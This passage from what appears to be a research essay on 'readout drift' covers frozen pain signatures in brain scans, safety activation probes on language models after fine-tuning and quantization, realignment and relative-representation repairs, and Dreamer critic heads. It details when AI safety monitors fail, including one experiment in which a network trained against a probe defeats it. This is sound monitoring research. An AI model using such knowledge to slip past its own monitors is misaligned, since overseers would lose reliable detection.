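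A robot's pain head could learn in the same way if it assigned credit to remembered features as well as present ones. If a robot knew that steam usually comes with a hiss and was then burned by silent steam, it could later predict pain when it heard a hiss. But it would have to learn that steam and hissing go together before it was burned.

The brain may also have more than one way to do this. Holmes, Raipuria and colleagues (2018), in *Danger Changes the Way the Mammalian Brain Stores Information About Innocuous Events*, found that rats needed the perirhinal cortex, not the basolateral amygdala, to store a link between two harmless cues when they learned it in a safe place. Yet Robinson, Jones and Whitt (2021), in *Excitotoxic lesions of the perirhinal cortex leave intact rats’ gustatory sensory preconditioning*, damaged the same cortex in rats that learned pairs of flavours. When one flavour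 in a pair was later followed by illness, the rats still avoided the other. Robinson and colleagues think different procedures engage different mechanisms, so Wong's result may not apply to every innate signal.

### Being told that the danger has moved

An experimenter can change what a person knows with a single sentence. In an instructed reversal, people learn that one cue predicts a shock and another doesn't. The experimenter then tells them that the cues have swapped roles. According to *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (2023), sweating, heart rate and pupil responses to the cues can all reverse immediately, before anyone has felt a shock under the new arrangement.

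The amygdala seems slower than some other brain regions to reflect what people are told about a threat. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), two groups saw the same sequence of cues and unpleasant shocks, but only one was told when the cue that signalled shocks switched. In the uninformed group, activity in the amygdala, the striatum and part of the frontal cortex fit a model of gradual learning. In the informed group, activity in the striatum and frontal cortex changed as soon as participants were told, as did their sweating, but amygdala activity still followed the history of shocks.

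A head with frozen weights could produce an immediate reversal. Someone who hears that the blue square now means a shock will think of a shock when the blue square appears. If the head already has a large weight on that thought, its forecast rises straight away because the cue now activates different features. This could only happen because the participants had already experienced shocks, whereas Byrnes had not experienced cocaine.

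The amygdala result is harder to interpret because brain scans can show that its activity followed the shocks, but not how the rest of the brain used that activity. The sweating must have relied on up-to-date information from elsewhere. If the amygdala contains a slower predictor, an observer who read only that predictor would have judged the wrong cue dangerous, even though the person knew it wasn't.

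Knowledge of categories can also spread a fear to new things. In 2012 Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues showed people pictures of animals and tools and paired many of the pictures in one category with shocks. Each picture appeared only once, but people began to sweat more at new pictures from that category. A learned predictor could do this by putting weight on a feature such as "animal", which any new animal would activate. But the participants had known what an animal was since childhood, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a fear when the category changes, as when a child learns that whales aren't fish.

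### Training a pain detector on brain scans

The experiments above reveal the brain's own predictors through behaviour and bodily reactions. Researchers have also built external detectors that read pain from brain activity. The best known is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), which Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) trained on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The NPS is a probe whose output the brain never uses, so its errors are not errors in the person's own sense of danger.

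The training data came from 20 healthy people who felt four levels of heat on the forearm, from harmless warmth to strong pain, and rated each one. The researchers divided the brain scans into cubes three millimetres wide and kept those in regions that earlier studies had linked to pain. Regression then gave each cube a weight, as in a linear critic head, so that the weighted sum predicted the ratings. For people left out of the training, the predictions were off by about one point on a nine-point scale.

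They then fixed the weights and tested the detector on 94 more people in three further studies. The last column gives the results of an easier test, identifying which of two conditions from the same person was more painful.

| Study | Comparison | AUC | Correct choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Painful heat and warmth | 0.95 | 100% |
| 1 | Painful heat and waiting for it | 0.99 | 100% |
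| 1 | Painful heat and recalling it | 0.96 | 100% |
| 2 | Painful heat and warmth | 0.92 | 100% |
| 2 | Strong and mild harmless warmth | 0.79 | 100% |
| 3 | Painful heat and a photo of an ex-partner | 0.88 | 95% |
| 3 | Photos of an ex-partner and a friend | 0.57 | 56% |

The participants in the third study had recently gone through a breakup and still felt rejected. Looking at a photo of their ex-partner was about as unpleasant for them as the heat and activated many of the same brain regions, but the detector's response didn't distinguish that photo from one of a friend. In the fourth study, the opioid painkiller remifentanil reduced the detector's response by 53% at its peak, whether or not people knew they were getting it.

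These results show that frozen weights can work on new people and a different scanner. The cut-off between pain and no pain was less reliable. Wager and colleagues had to estimate a new one for the second scanner, and in the third study the original cut-off classed 27% of the responses to an ex-partner as pain. The NPS also distinguished two levels of warmth that nobody found painful, so it partly tracks how intense a sensation is.

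### Pain or anything that demands attention

The regions that contribute to the NPS belong to what researchers often call the pain matrix. Many have treated activity there as specific to pain because, as *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* notes, it reliably accompanies pain and is often stronger when the pain is stronger. Giandomenico Iannetti, André Mouraux and other critics reply that activity can accompany pain without being specific to it. Pain is also salient, meaning that it draws attention, and so is a sudden loud noise. *A Multisensory fMRI Investigation of Nociceptive-Preferential Cortical Regions and Responses* (2021) notes that other senses can activate almost every cortical region in the matrix. On this view, a detector could easily pick up salience, a correlate of pain, instead of pain itself.

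Some people are born unable to feel pain, so researchers can study how they respond to a salient stimulus without the pain. In *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) pressed a fine point into the hands of two such people and four controls. The two have a genetic mutation that blocks pain but leaves their sense of touch intact. Both groups rated the sensation as about equally intense, but only the controls called it painful. The pain matrix was active in everyone, with no significant difference between the groups.

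The study compared only two people with four, so only a very large difference would have been significant, and the result can't establish that the responses were equal. It does show that strong activity in these regions can occur without pain, since one clear case would be enough to show that. But Salomons and colleagues measured each region's overall activity and did not calculate the NPS. A weighted pattern like the NPS can distinguish two conditions that activate a region equally.

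Wager and colleagues had already used this argument to defend their detector, the NPS. They took three regions that responded more to the ex-partner than to the friend and tested each using only the NPS weights for that region. These local patterns still separated physical pain from rejection, with about 78% of choices correct on average, but did little better than chance at telling the two photos apart. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015) found that the NPS followed people's reported pain more closely than it followed the heat itself. The NPS also extends beyond skin pain. In *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (2020), brain activity during painful stimulation of the skin and of internal organs matched the NPS about 4 times as well as a signature for social rejection and 12 times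 as well as one for negative emotion. But the match was still weak, with an average correlation of only 0.07.

Newer papers still disagree about whether these brain responses are specific to pain. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (2025) again found that painful and harmless stimuli activate roughly the same regions. Brain responses were more closely related to a person's sensitivity when the stimulus was painful than when it was a touch, sound or light, but the relationship wasn't unique to pain. *Domain-General Neural Effects of Associative Learning and Expectations* (2025) compared groups that experienced painful heat, salty tastes and sweet tastes. The heat group had the strongest and widest activity, but no difference between the groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *From the Pain Matrix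 to Functional Networks*, a 2026 review, repeats the salience objection and favours explanations based on changing networks over a dedicated pain system. By contrast, *Nature exposure induces analgesic effects by acting on nociception-related neural processing* (2025) describes the signature as highly specific to pain and uses it to argue that natural scenes reduce pain-related processing.

### Breathlessness, finger tapping and pressure

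A detector that doesn't respond to rejection may still respond to bodily sensations other than pain. Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021), including Wager, tested this in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*. They made breathing difficult for 40 people, who had learned which symbol on a screen warned of it. The NPS responded to the breathlessness and almost as strongly to the warning. It responded most strongly when participants tapped their fingers against their thumb. The results for breathlessness and its anticipation held in a second group of 19 people.

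Harrison and colleagues conclude that a response above zero doesn't show that someone is in pain. Neither group felt painful stimuli, so the experiment can't show whether the response to tapping would have passed a calibrated cut-off. They suggest checking the dorsal posterior insula separately, because that part of the pattern didn't respond positively to any of the three conditions. This check would be a second detector with fewer inputs, like the pain head that reads only touch and temperature.

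Harrison and colleagues suggest that the signature had done well on rejection, distressing pictures and other emotional tests because those engage quite different brain systems from pain. Finger tapping involves sensation, attention and movement, as pain usually does. Passing many tests can therefore give a misleading picture of a detector if all the tests are unlike pain in the same way.

The NPS may also respond more strongly to the type of pain it was trained on. *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* (2025) tested heat and pressure at three levels of rated pain. The NPS response depended on the type of stimulus as well as the level, and was largest for heat at the highest level. The NPS was originally trained only on heat data, but the comparison doesn't show that this caused the difference.

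### When the detector and the person disagree

Wager's first study trained the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) to predict people's pain ratings, but the ratings rose with the temperature. The NPS could therefore have learned to track either the pain people felt or the signals from their skin. Placebos separate the two because they change how much pain people report without changing the heat. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebo treatments had only very small effects on the NPS. They concluded that placebos work mostly through brain mechanisms other than those that process signals of possible injury.

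The NPS does not reflect most of the relief that a placebo brings. This is a failure if the NPS is meant to detect felt pain, but not if it is meant to detect signals from threatened tissue. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) found that neither the NPS nor other existing signatures could predict facial expressions during painful heat.

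A pain predictor in the brain should respond before the pain arrives, whereas Wager and colleagues counted it as a success that the NPS stayed low while people waited for the heat. The NPS's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the brain forecasts harm, and its false alarms for finger tapping don't suggest that anyone's brain expects finger tapping to hurt. Experiments on learning are more informative about the brain's forecasts. *Shared and distinct neural pathways of aversive and appetitive pain-related learning* (Li, Busch and colleagues, 2026) describes scans of 68 people as they learned about cues related to pain and as that learning was later extinguished. With this design, researchers can follow a predictor as a cue's meaning changes, although the scans still record only activity that accompanies the prediction.

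Brain damage can show whether pain requires the brain activity that a predictor uses. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of the brain. The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), a pain predictor trained on brain scans, draws on activity in all three regions. Yet the patient felt pain normally, and sometimes excessively, judging by reports, facial expressions, withdrawal and bodily reactions. This is a single case, and the brain may have adapted after the damage, but it suggests that a predictor can be accurate in healthy people while relying partly on activity that pain doesn't require.

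## Frozen heads on networks that have been retrained

Researchers can test whether a frozen probe still works after a language model is retrained. They train the probe on the model's features, freeze the probe, update the model, and run the same texts through the new version. Since the probe and the labels are also unchanged, any loss of accuracy must come from changes in the features. The Neurologic Pain Signature has fixed weights too, but researchers can't test it this way because they can't retrain a brain and scan it again.

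These experiments are easier to interpret than brain recordings, because researchers can record all of the network's activity and repeat a test exactly. But unlike a critic head, a probe doesn't influence what the model does, and its labels usually come from people rather than fixed circuitry. Most probes also classify text the model has just read, for example as harmful or harmless, rather than predict a later signal.

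### Twelve updates to two language models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran this experiment on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes were linear, and each read one of six layers at the end of the prompt. They detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan calls the last of these a refusal detector, although its labels describe the request, not whether the model refuses it.

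Five of the twelve updates were types of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory to run. The other seven were types of fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. All seven used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Duan trained three sets of extra weights, one on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests and one on removing private information. These gave three updates, and merging each set into the original weights gave three more. The seventh, QLoRA, trained extra weights for safety on top of a quantized model.

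Duan counted each combination of model, detector, update, layer and training sample as one cell. Duan completed only 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells because some quantized versions of Gemma weren't available.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
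| Quantization, weights and activity | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan attributes the difference to the purpose of quantization, which is meant to keep a model's outputs the same and apparently keeps most of the features in place too. Fine-tuning isn't meant to preserve outputs. Merging the extra weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights themselves, not from how the software applied them. QLoRA looks worse than LoRA, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the QLoRA cells all come from safety training while the LoRA cells average over three kinds of training.

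Losses varied even more between detectors than between updates. Across all twelve updates, 57% of the cells for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates include the quantized models, and quantization rarely caused a large loss, so the rate for private information after fine-tuning alone must have been between 82% and 86%.

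Duan suggests two reasons why the private-information detector did so badly. The property is narrow, so it may depend on minor features that training easily displaces, and some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled private information. But fine-tuning on the behavior a detector tracks doesn't always spoil the detector, since the refusal detector stayed fairly stable even when the fine-tuning was about refusing unsafe requests.

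AUC can make the losses look smaller than they would be in use. It measures how well a detector ranks examples, but an alarm needs a cut-off. For the high-stakes detector, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but with a cut-off that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, the share of high-stakes prompts it caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

### Refitting the probe or mapping the features back

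To distinguish readout drift from erasure, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the information was still linearly readable. In an experiment that trained a network against a probe, the frozen probe also failed even though the classes stayed separable.

Duan also tested realignment, which needs no new labels, using pairs of activity patterns that the old and new versions of each model produced for the same prompts. Of the 216 cells tested, 105 hadn't lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111.

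A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or scored above 0.70. This is a lenient standard, and typical results were much better. The private-information detectors had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC in the update, and after realignment they scored 0.85 to 0.86, about the same as before. The harmful-request detectors also returned to their original level. When Duan used random rotations or mismatched the pairs, the probes got much worse, so the repair depended on finding the right map.

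This is encouraging for a system with many critic heads. Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, and used it for all four detectors. Byrnes's 30,000 monitoring heads could share a map in the same way, although it would have to preserve many more directions than four detectors need. The repair can be made without labels, but labels are needed to check whether it worked.

Duan tested each update separately, but a world model that never stops learning would need a series of repairs. Engineers could map every new version directly to the original, but the two might eventually differ too much for a simple map. They could instead map each version to the one before, but small errors could then add up, as they did in Micou and O'Leary's decoder.

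Labelled tests could go first to the heads most likely to fail. Duan trained a model to predict each probe's loss before the update, using facts such as its layer, its original accuracy and how well it separated the classes. For a kind of update that was missing from the training data, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. The improvement was much smaller for a new language model (0.67 against 0.64), and Duan recommends the predictor only for deciding what to check first.

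### Describing an input by its distance from known examples

Realignment repairs the features after they have moved. Another approach is to give the head inputs that should change less in the first place. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by how far it lies from a fixed set of reference examples. The distance between two activity patterns u and v is the angle between them:

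distance = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|))

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the patterns. With 300 reference examples, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, however many features the model has. A linear probe then learns a weight for each angle.

The 60-degree rotation that made the robot's pain head fail shows how this could help. Suppose the reference examples are a knife cut, with features (1, 0), and a doorbell, with features (0, 1). A needle prick lies 10 degrees from the knife cut and 80 from the doorbell, while a ringing phone lies 80 degrees from the knife cut and 10 from the doorbell. An ordinary head applies the weights (1, 0) directly to the features. A second head forecasts pain as 1 − angle/90, where the angle is measured in degrees from the knife cut.

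| Head | Needle, before | Phone, before | Needle, after | Phone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Distance head, references run through the new model | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Distance head, references kept from the old model | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

After the rotation, the ordinary head predicts more pain for the phone than for the needle. The distance head isn't affected if engineers run the references through the new model, because the references rotate with everything else. If engineers keep the references' old activity patterns, the distance head fails too.

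Other changes can alter the angles. If the new model tripled the first feature and left the second unchanged, the phone would lie only 62 degrees from the knife cut, and its forecast would rise from 0.11 to 0.31.

### Moving a probe to a different model

Because the angles don't depend on the number of features, a probe trained on one model can run on a completely different one. The new model only has to process the reference examples, which don't need labels. Bakker and Louizos joined the activity of all layers into one long pattern before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to decide which layers of two models correspond.

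The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the trivia tasks, a probe predicted which answer to a question was correct, or which one the model would choose. In the safety task, a probe classified the model's reply as safe or unsafe, using labels from another AI model. In the maths task, a probe predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution (a token is a word or part of a word) whether the final answer would be right. The maths probe is the closest to a critic head, because it predicts an outcome that can later be checked automatically.

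For each new model, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that had worked best on the other models and compared its AUC above chance with that of a probe trained on the new model. The transferred probes kept 99% of the AUC above chance for the model's own choice, 91% for the correct trivia answer, 88% for maths and 85% for safety. In maths they reached an AUC of 0.78, the same as ordinary probes trained on each model with its own labels. Ordinary probes did not transfer between models in the trivia tasks. They performed at chance even between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and features.

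These results give some support to Wentworth's idea that different learners arrive at many of the same concepts. The evidence is limited because all of these models learned from human text and have broadly similar designs. A robot that learned from cameras and touch might form quite different concepts.

Some transfers failed completely. The maths probe scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. On Llama-3.2-3B, every transferred probe was close to chance at finding the correct answers in one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well. Both models contained the information, but it wasn't related to the reference examples in the way the transferred probes had learned.

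Nobody knows exactly why these transfers failed. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of its group on TruthfulQA, and across the trivia tasks, probes generally transferred worse to less accurate models. GPT-OSS-20B has an unusual architecture that sends different inputs through different parts of the network, but it differs from the other models in many other ways, and trivia probes transferred to it very well. Bakker and Louizos leave predicting such failures to future work. Without labels, an operator might not notice that a transferred head had stopped working.

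The choice of reference examples matters too. When both the model and the data changed, a safety probe trained on curated prompts scored only 0.65 on real conversations, which lay further from the references. A robot could have the same trouble when it moves from the kitchen to the garage. If all its references come from the kitchen, distances to them may be of little help in judging a live electrical cable.

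### Distances after fine-tuning

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether their method prevents readout drift when one model is updated. They trained probes to recognize unsafe requests on two sizes of Qwen2.5, froze the probes, and fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. On the smaller model, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.033 to 0.042 for distance probes that combined six layers. On the larger model, it fell by 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.012 for distance probes.

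The distance probes did well even though their references stayed as the old model had encoded them. In the rotation example, references protect a probe only if they move along with the other inputs. Re-encoding the references with the updated model didn't reliably help. On the smaller model with 512 examples, it made the losses considerably larger, at 0.058 and 0.065.

Much of the benefit seems to come from combining layers. On the larger model, distance probes that read only one layer did worse than ordinary probes, with losses of 0.065 to 0.130. Updating the references roughly halved the loss for these single-layer probes, so the rotation argument explains some of the loss. But the ordinary probes also read only one layer each, and an ordinary probe that read all six might have been more stable too.

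The ordinary probes lost more than Duan's results would suggest. Duan's refusal detector used the same set of requests and was the most stable of the four, with a median loss of at most 0.010 in the realignment tests. In Bakker and Louizos's experiment, a similar probe on the same 7-billion-parameter model lost at least five times as much on average. The gap may come from the different fine-tuning examples, or from a few layers with large losses, which can raise an average without affecting a median. A head that still works after one update may fail after the next, even if both updates are about the same subject.

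### Early probes that keep working

Some frozen probes keep working well as pretraining continues. Pretraining is the much longer stage before fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to predict text and acquires most of its knowledge. Liu, Lun and colleagues trained probes to forecast how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then applied them to later versions of the same model (*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, 2026). A probe trained after 200,000 steps of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining had an AUC of 0.76 at that point and 0.75 at the end. A probe trained at 1.4 million steps did only slightly better on the final model, at 0.78. On Apertus-8B, an early probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.74.

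The successful probe was a small nonlinear network that read every layer. A linear probe scored only 0.58 on the version it was trained on, so it had little accuracy to lose. A third type of probe, which used LoRA to adjust the model's weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 by the end of pretraining, as the weights its adjustments had been fitted to kept changing.

The evidence from Liu and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that the relationship between the model's activity and its success is an invariant property of the architecture. Some questions are hard for every version of a model, so a probe that detected hard questions could keep a good AUC without tracking the model's ability. Their experiment with damaged models suggests that this is part of the explanation. When they added random noise to the weights, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's average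 forecast fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, and its AUC hardly changed. A critic head with this fault could still rank plans correctly by risk while badly underestimating how dangerous they had all become.

Where a probe reads can matter as much as how long the model has trained. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes to distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, and compared six base models, which had only been pretrained, with versions trained further as assistants. Laubrock measured the probes' accuracy by d′, the separation between the two classes in standard deviations. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92.

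When moved between the two versions, probes that read the activity at the words of the text lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth, which would lower an AUC of 0.92 to about 0.90. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. A loss of 1 would lower the same AUC to 0.76. The further training seems to have mostly preserved the model's description of the text and changed how the model turns that description into an answer.

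The good result on the text warrants some caution. Many of those probes scored nearly perfectly, which can hide a loss, although the short chat messages gave similar results without this problem. Laubrock also rescaled each version's features separately, which removes any simple shift or stretch before the features reach the probe. A truly frozen head would have to work without this rescaling.

Readout drift doesn't explain all of the losses at the answer position either. In four of the six model families, even a new probe did worse there after the further training on at least one set of texts, so some of the information had disappeared or become harder for a linear head to extract.

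This helps to explain Duan's large losses, because Duan's probes read the end of the prompt, where Laubrock's probes also failed. In a smaller test, Duan found that probes that read the model's response lost more (0.082) than probes that read the prompt (0.030). The probes that lasted best in the other studies combined several layers or read the text itself. Designers of a critic head might therefore do better to connect it to features that describe the situation than to features that prepare the next action. However, a head that judges plans has to read the plan, so it can't entirely avoid features that prepare the next action.

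### How far fine-tuning resembles learning new concepts

In most of these experiments, the model could already represent the property that the probe detected. Gemma and Qwen could represent private information before Duan fine-tuned them, and the fine-tuning mainly changed how they used it. Byrnes worries about a world model that learns things it couldn't represent before, or rebuilds its old concepts on a new foundation.

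Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, examined how much old knowledge survives fine-tuning. They trained small networks on an artificial language in which every symbol could expand into several equivalent sequences, then deleted half of the rules and continued training on what was left. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted sequences, but their features still represented a deleted sequence as equivalent to the remaining ones for much longer, often by orders of magnitude. A small model pretrained on English and French behaved similarly. During fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, while its features for coherent French began to deteriorate only later.

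At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour took about ten times as long to change, but the features took about a hundred times as long to be lost. The times scaled differently because the training data pushed the behaviour steadily in one direction, while the features deteriorated in a random walk as random changes in the weights accumulated. A penalty for moving away from the original weights could prevent the loss of the features altogether.

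A robot that has learned to avoid burns could therefore retain its features for burns for a long time without practice and still lose them eventually. However, Luo and colleagues compared features within each version of the network and fitted new linear probes to each one. These tests can detect erasure but not readout drift, so a frozen head could have failed long before the features faded.

One experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to learning new concepts. They replaced the rules at one level of the language, so that familiar symbols expanded in unfamiliar ways. The networks at first relied on the patterns below that level, then relearned the levels above. Their features temporarily distinguished symbols less well at the changed level, above it and just below it, while features further down changed less. When the changed level was lower, the networks had more to relearn and took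 longer.

If a world model behaved like this, a head that relied on basic features such as heat could keep its meaning when the robot's understanding of cooking changed, while a head for "what the user wants" could lose its meaning when the concept of a user changed. But the experiment can't show what happened to the old meanings, because it didn't include a frozen head and measured the features only against the new rules.

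Pretraining is in some ways a better comparison than fine-tuning, because the network learns by prediction, as Byrnes's world model would, and keeps acquiring facts and skills. Liu and colleagues' early probes still worked after much more pretraining. But the model could already answer many of the questions by 200,000 steps, and the questions stayed the same throughout, so the probes never had to judge a subject the model had only just learned to represent. Realignment would not help with such a subject, for the same reason it could not help with the robot's live cable.

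The frozen probes therefore show that readout drift is a practical problem. It often appears after modest training on familiar subjects, and engineers can usually repair it if they still have the old model. The rates don't carry over to a critic head in a brain-like system, which might do better than Duan's probes if it read several layers, or worse if the world model kept reorganizing the concepts the head depended on.

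## Heads that keep learning while the network changes

Duan's probes lost accuracy because nothing corrected them after the network changed. In Byrnes's design, most critic heads keep receiving corrections. Reinforcement-learning agents already have such heads, which learn to predict rewards while the network that supplies their features is also learning.

### From fixed features to learned ones

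Horde, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011, learns many predictions in parallel. Each one forecasts a single signal, such as a robot's sensor reading, over its own time span. According to *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), the inputs are typically a sparse encoding of the raw sensor data and the system's predictions from the previous time step. If engineers fix the encoding in advance, only the fed-back predictions can drift as the system learns.

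Later designs used separate predictions to make learning easier. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds on Horde by splitting an agent's reward into parts and learning a simpler value function for each. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues built agents with one module for each bodily need. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also covers networks that take a goal as an input, so one network can replace any number of separate predictors. Designers could use one instead of Byrnes's 30,000 monitoring heads, but an error in the shared part could then affect every forecast.

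The current agents most similar to the proposal are those of the Dreamer family, which have fewer heads than Horde but learn their own features. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model turns each observation into features and predicts how they will change after an action. A reward head predicts the reward at each step, and a value head, or critic, predicts the total future reward, counting later rewards slightly less.

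The reward head learns from recorded experience and gets a true value at every step, including a zero when nothing happens. Byrnes's heads get no zero while the fixed circuitry defers to them. The value head gets less direct feedback than the reward head, because it learns mainly from short sequences generated by the world model, and its targets combine the reward head's forecasts with its own forecasts for later steps. To stabilize learning, DreamerV3 pulls the value head's outputs towards those of a copy whose weights are a slowly updated average of its own.

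Both heads start with output weights of zero because random weights could produce large false rewards and delay learning. The robot's pain head would have had the same problem if the weights on its 400 new features in the garage had been random.

### Whether a head's errors change its features

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced DreamerV2, in which the value head's errors leave the world model unchanged. In DreamerV3, errors in predicting reward and value can both change the world model's features. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either these errors or the errors in reconstructing observations from changing the features, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This suggests that a world model can learn most of what it needs without the heads' errors, which is encouraging for Byrnes's plan to keep the heads read-only.

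In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train Dreamer 4 in stages. They first train the world model on video, then train it further together with a reward head. Finally, they freeze the world model and update only the value head and the part that chooses actions. They note that training the whole model in this last stage helps slightly, but that the reward head must then keep training to preserve its function. They therefore expect a head to deteriorate if the network changes and the head gets no corrections.

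In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) reproduced Dreamer 4 and let the reward head's errors change the world model for 30,000 training steps. Across 200 tasks, the world model's predictions were no better or worse than those of a version trained without rewards. That comparison can't show whether the features moved, because rotating them would leave the predictions just as good.

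The agents in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) come closer to Byrnes's separation. They explore out of curiosity, with separate value heads for curiosity and the task, and their reward head reads the features without changing them. But when the agents later practise a task, its rewards update the shared world model.

If a head is kept read-only, the world model may never learn the information the head needs. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained a DreamerV3-style model on images in which four hidden quantities competed with a much more conspicuous distraction. When a head had to predict all four, a probe could recover them from the features with an R² (the share of variation a prediction explains) of 0.765. When the head predicted a single value that combined them, the R² was only 0.10. Each additional independent target made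 exactly one more quantity recoverable, including when the training signal came through the value head. Where the quantities were plainly visible in every image, the model learned them through reconstruction, and the heads added nothing.

In another environment, Vakalis trained a model only to predict the next token. The model failed to represent a quantity that accounted for about 0.3% of its prediction loss, and adding a head for that quantity solved the problem. A robot's world model could likewise fail to represent a subtle sign of danger that made as little difference to its predictions. A read-only pain head could not then detect that sign, no matter how often it was corrected.

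Designers can also restrict what a head reads. *CausalDreamer* (2026) sorts the features into groups and lets the reward head read only the groups meant to matter for reward. When only the background changed in two scenes, those groups accounted for 21% and 26% of the resulting change in the features, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding parts of an ordinary representation. Such a head should be less sensitive to a newly painted kitchen, though the test changed only the scene and did not train the network further.

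### Four tasks in a row

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether continually trained heads keep up with changes in their features. A DreamerV3 agent learned four tasks in sequence in simple grid worlds, including opening a locked door and getting past lava. It stored all its experience and kept training its world model and heads on all of it.

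By the end, the agent had lost much of its skill at one early task, which required finding a way past a wall. It scored between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs, below the passing score of 0.6. The reward head showed no such loss. Nijjer measured the gap between the head's predictions at moments of success and at moments without reward. On this task, the final gap was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its size just after the agent had learned the task. The head also did well on the agent's recent attempts and predicted no false rewards when they failed.

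The features had moved. Nijjer ran old situations through the updated network and measured how strongly a frozen readout still favored the old actions. It no longer favored them for the lost task (a margin of −0.25), but it still strongly favored them for two other tasks (4.5 and 2.7). In a harsher test without stored experience, after the agent had learned one task, Nijjer froze the part that chooses actions and let the world model learn another. The agent's score on the first task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07. Without further practice on that task, the world model may have lost the information altogether, so the drop could reflect erasure as well as readout drift.

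Replaying stored experience solves much of the problem of rare corrections. A recording of a burn contains the robot's camera images and sensor readings, along with the pain signal that followed. The current world model can process the images again at any time, producing up-to-date features with a true value attached. If the robot replayed a recorded burn every hour, its features would rotate by only 0.1 degrees between corrections, compared with 72 degrees between monthly injuries. Replaying painless moments with a value of zero would also correct the false forecast for the timer's beep. However, the robot has to keep the raw recordings, because stored features would go out of date, and it can't replay an injury it has never had.

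Nijjer's evidence on the value head is harder to interpret. The head's average forecast for situations from old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91, which Nijjer counts as retention. But a value head should predict what the agent will achieve with its current behaviour, and on one task that behaviour had become much worse. The forecasts could still be right if most of the stored situations were close to the goal, but otherwise they had become too high.

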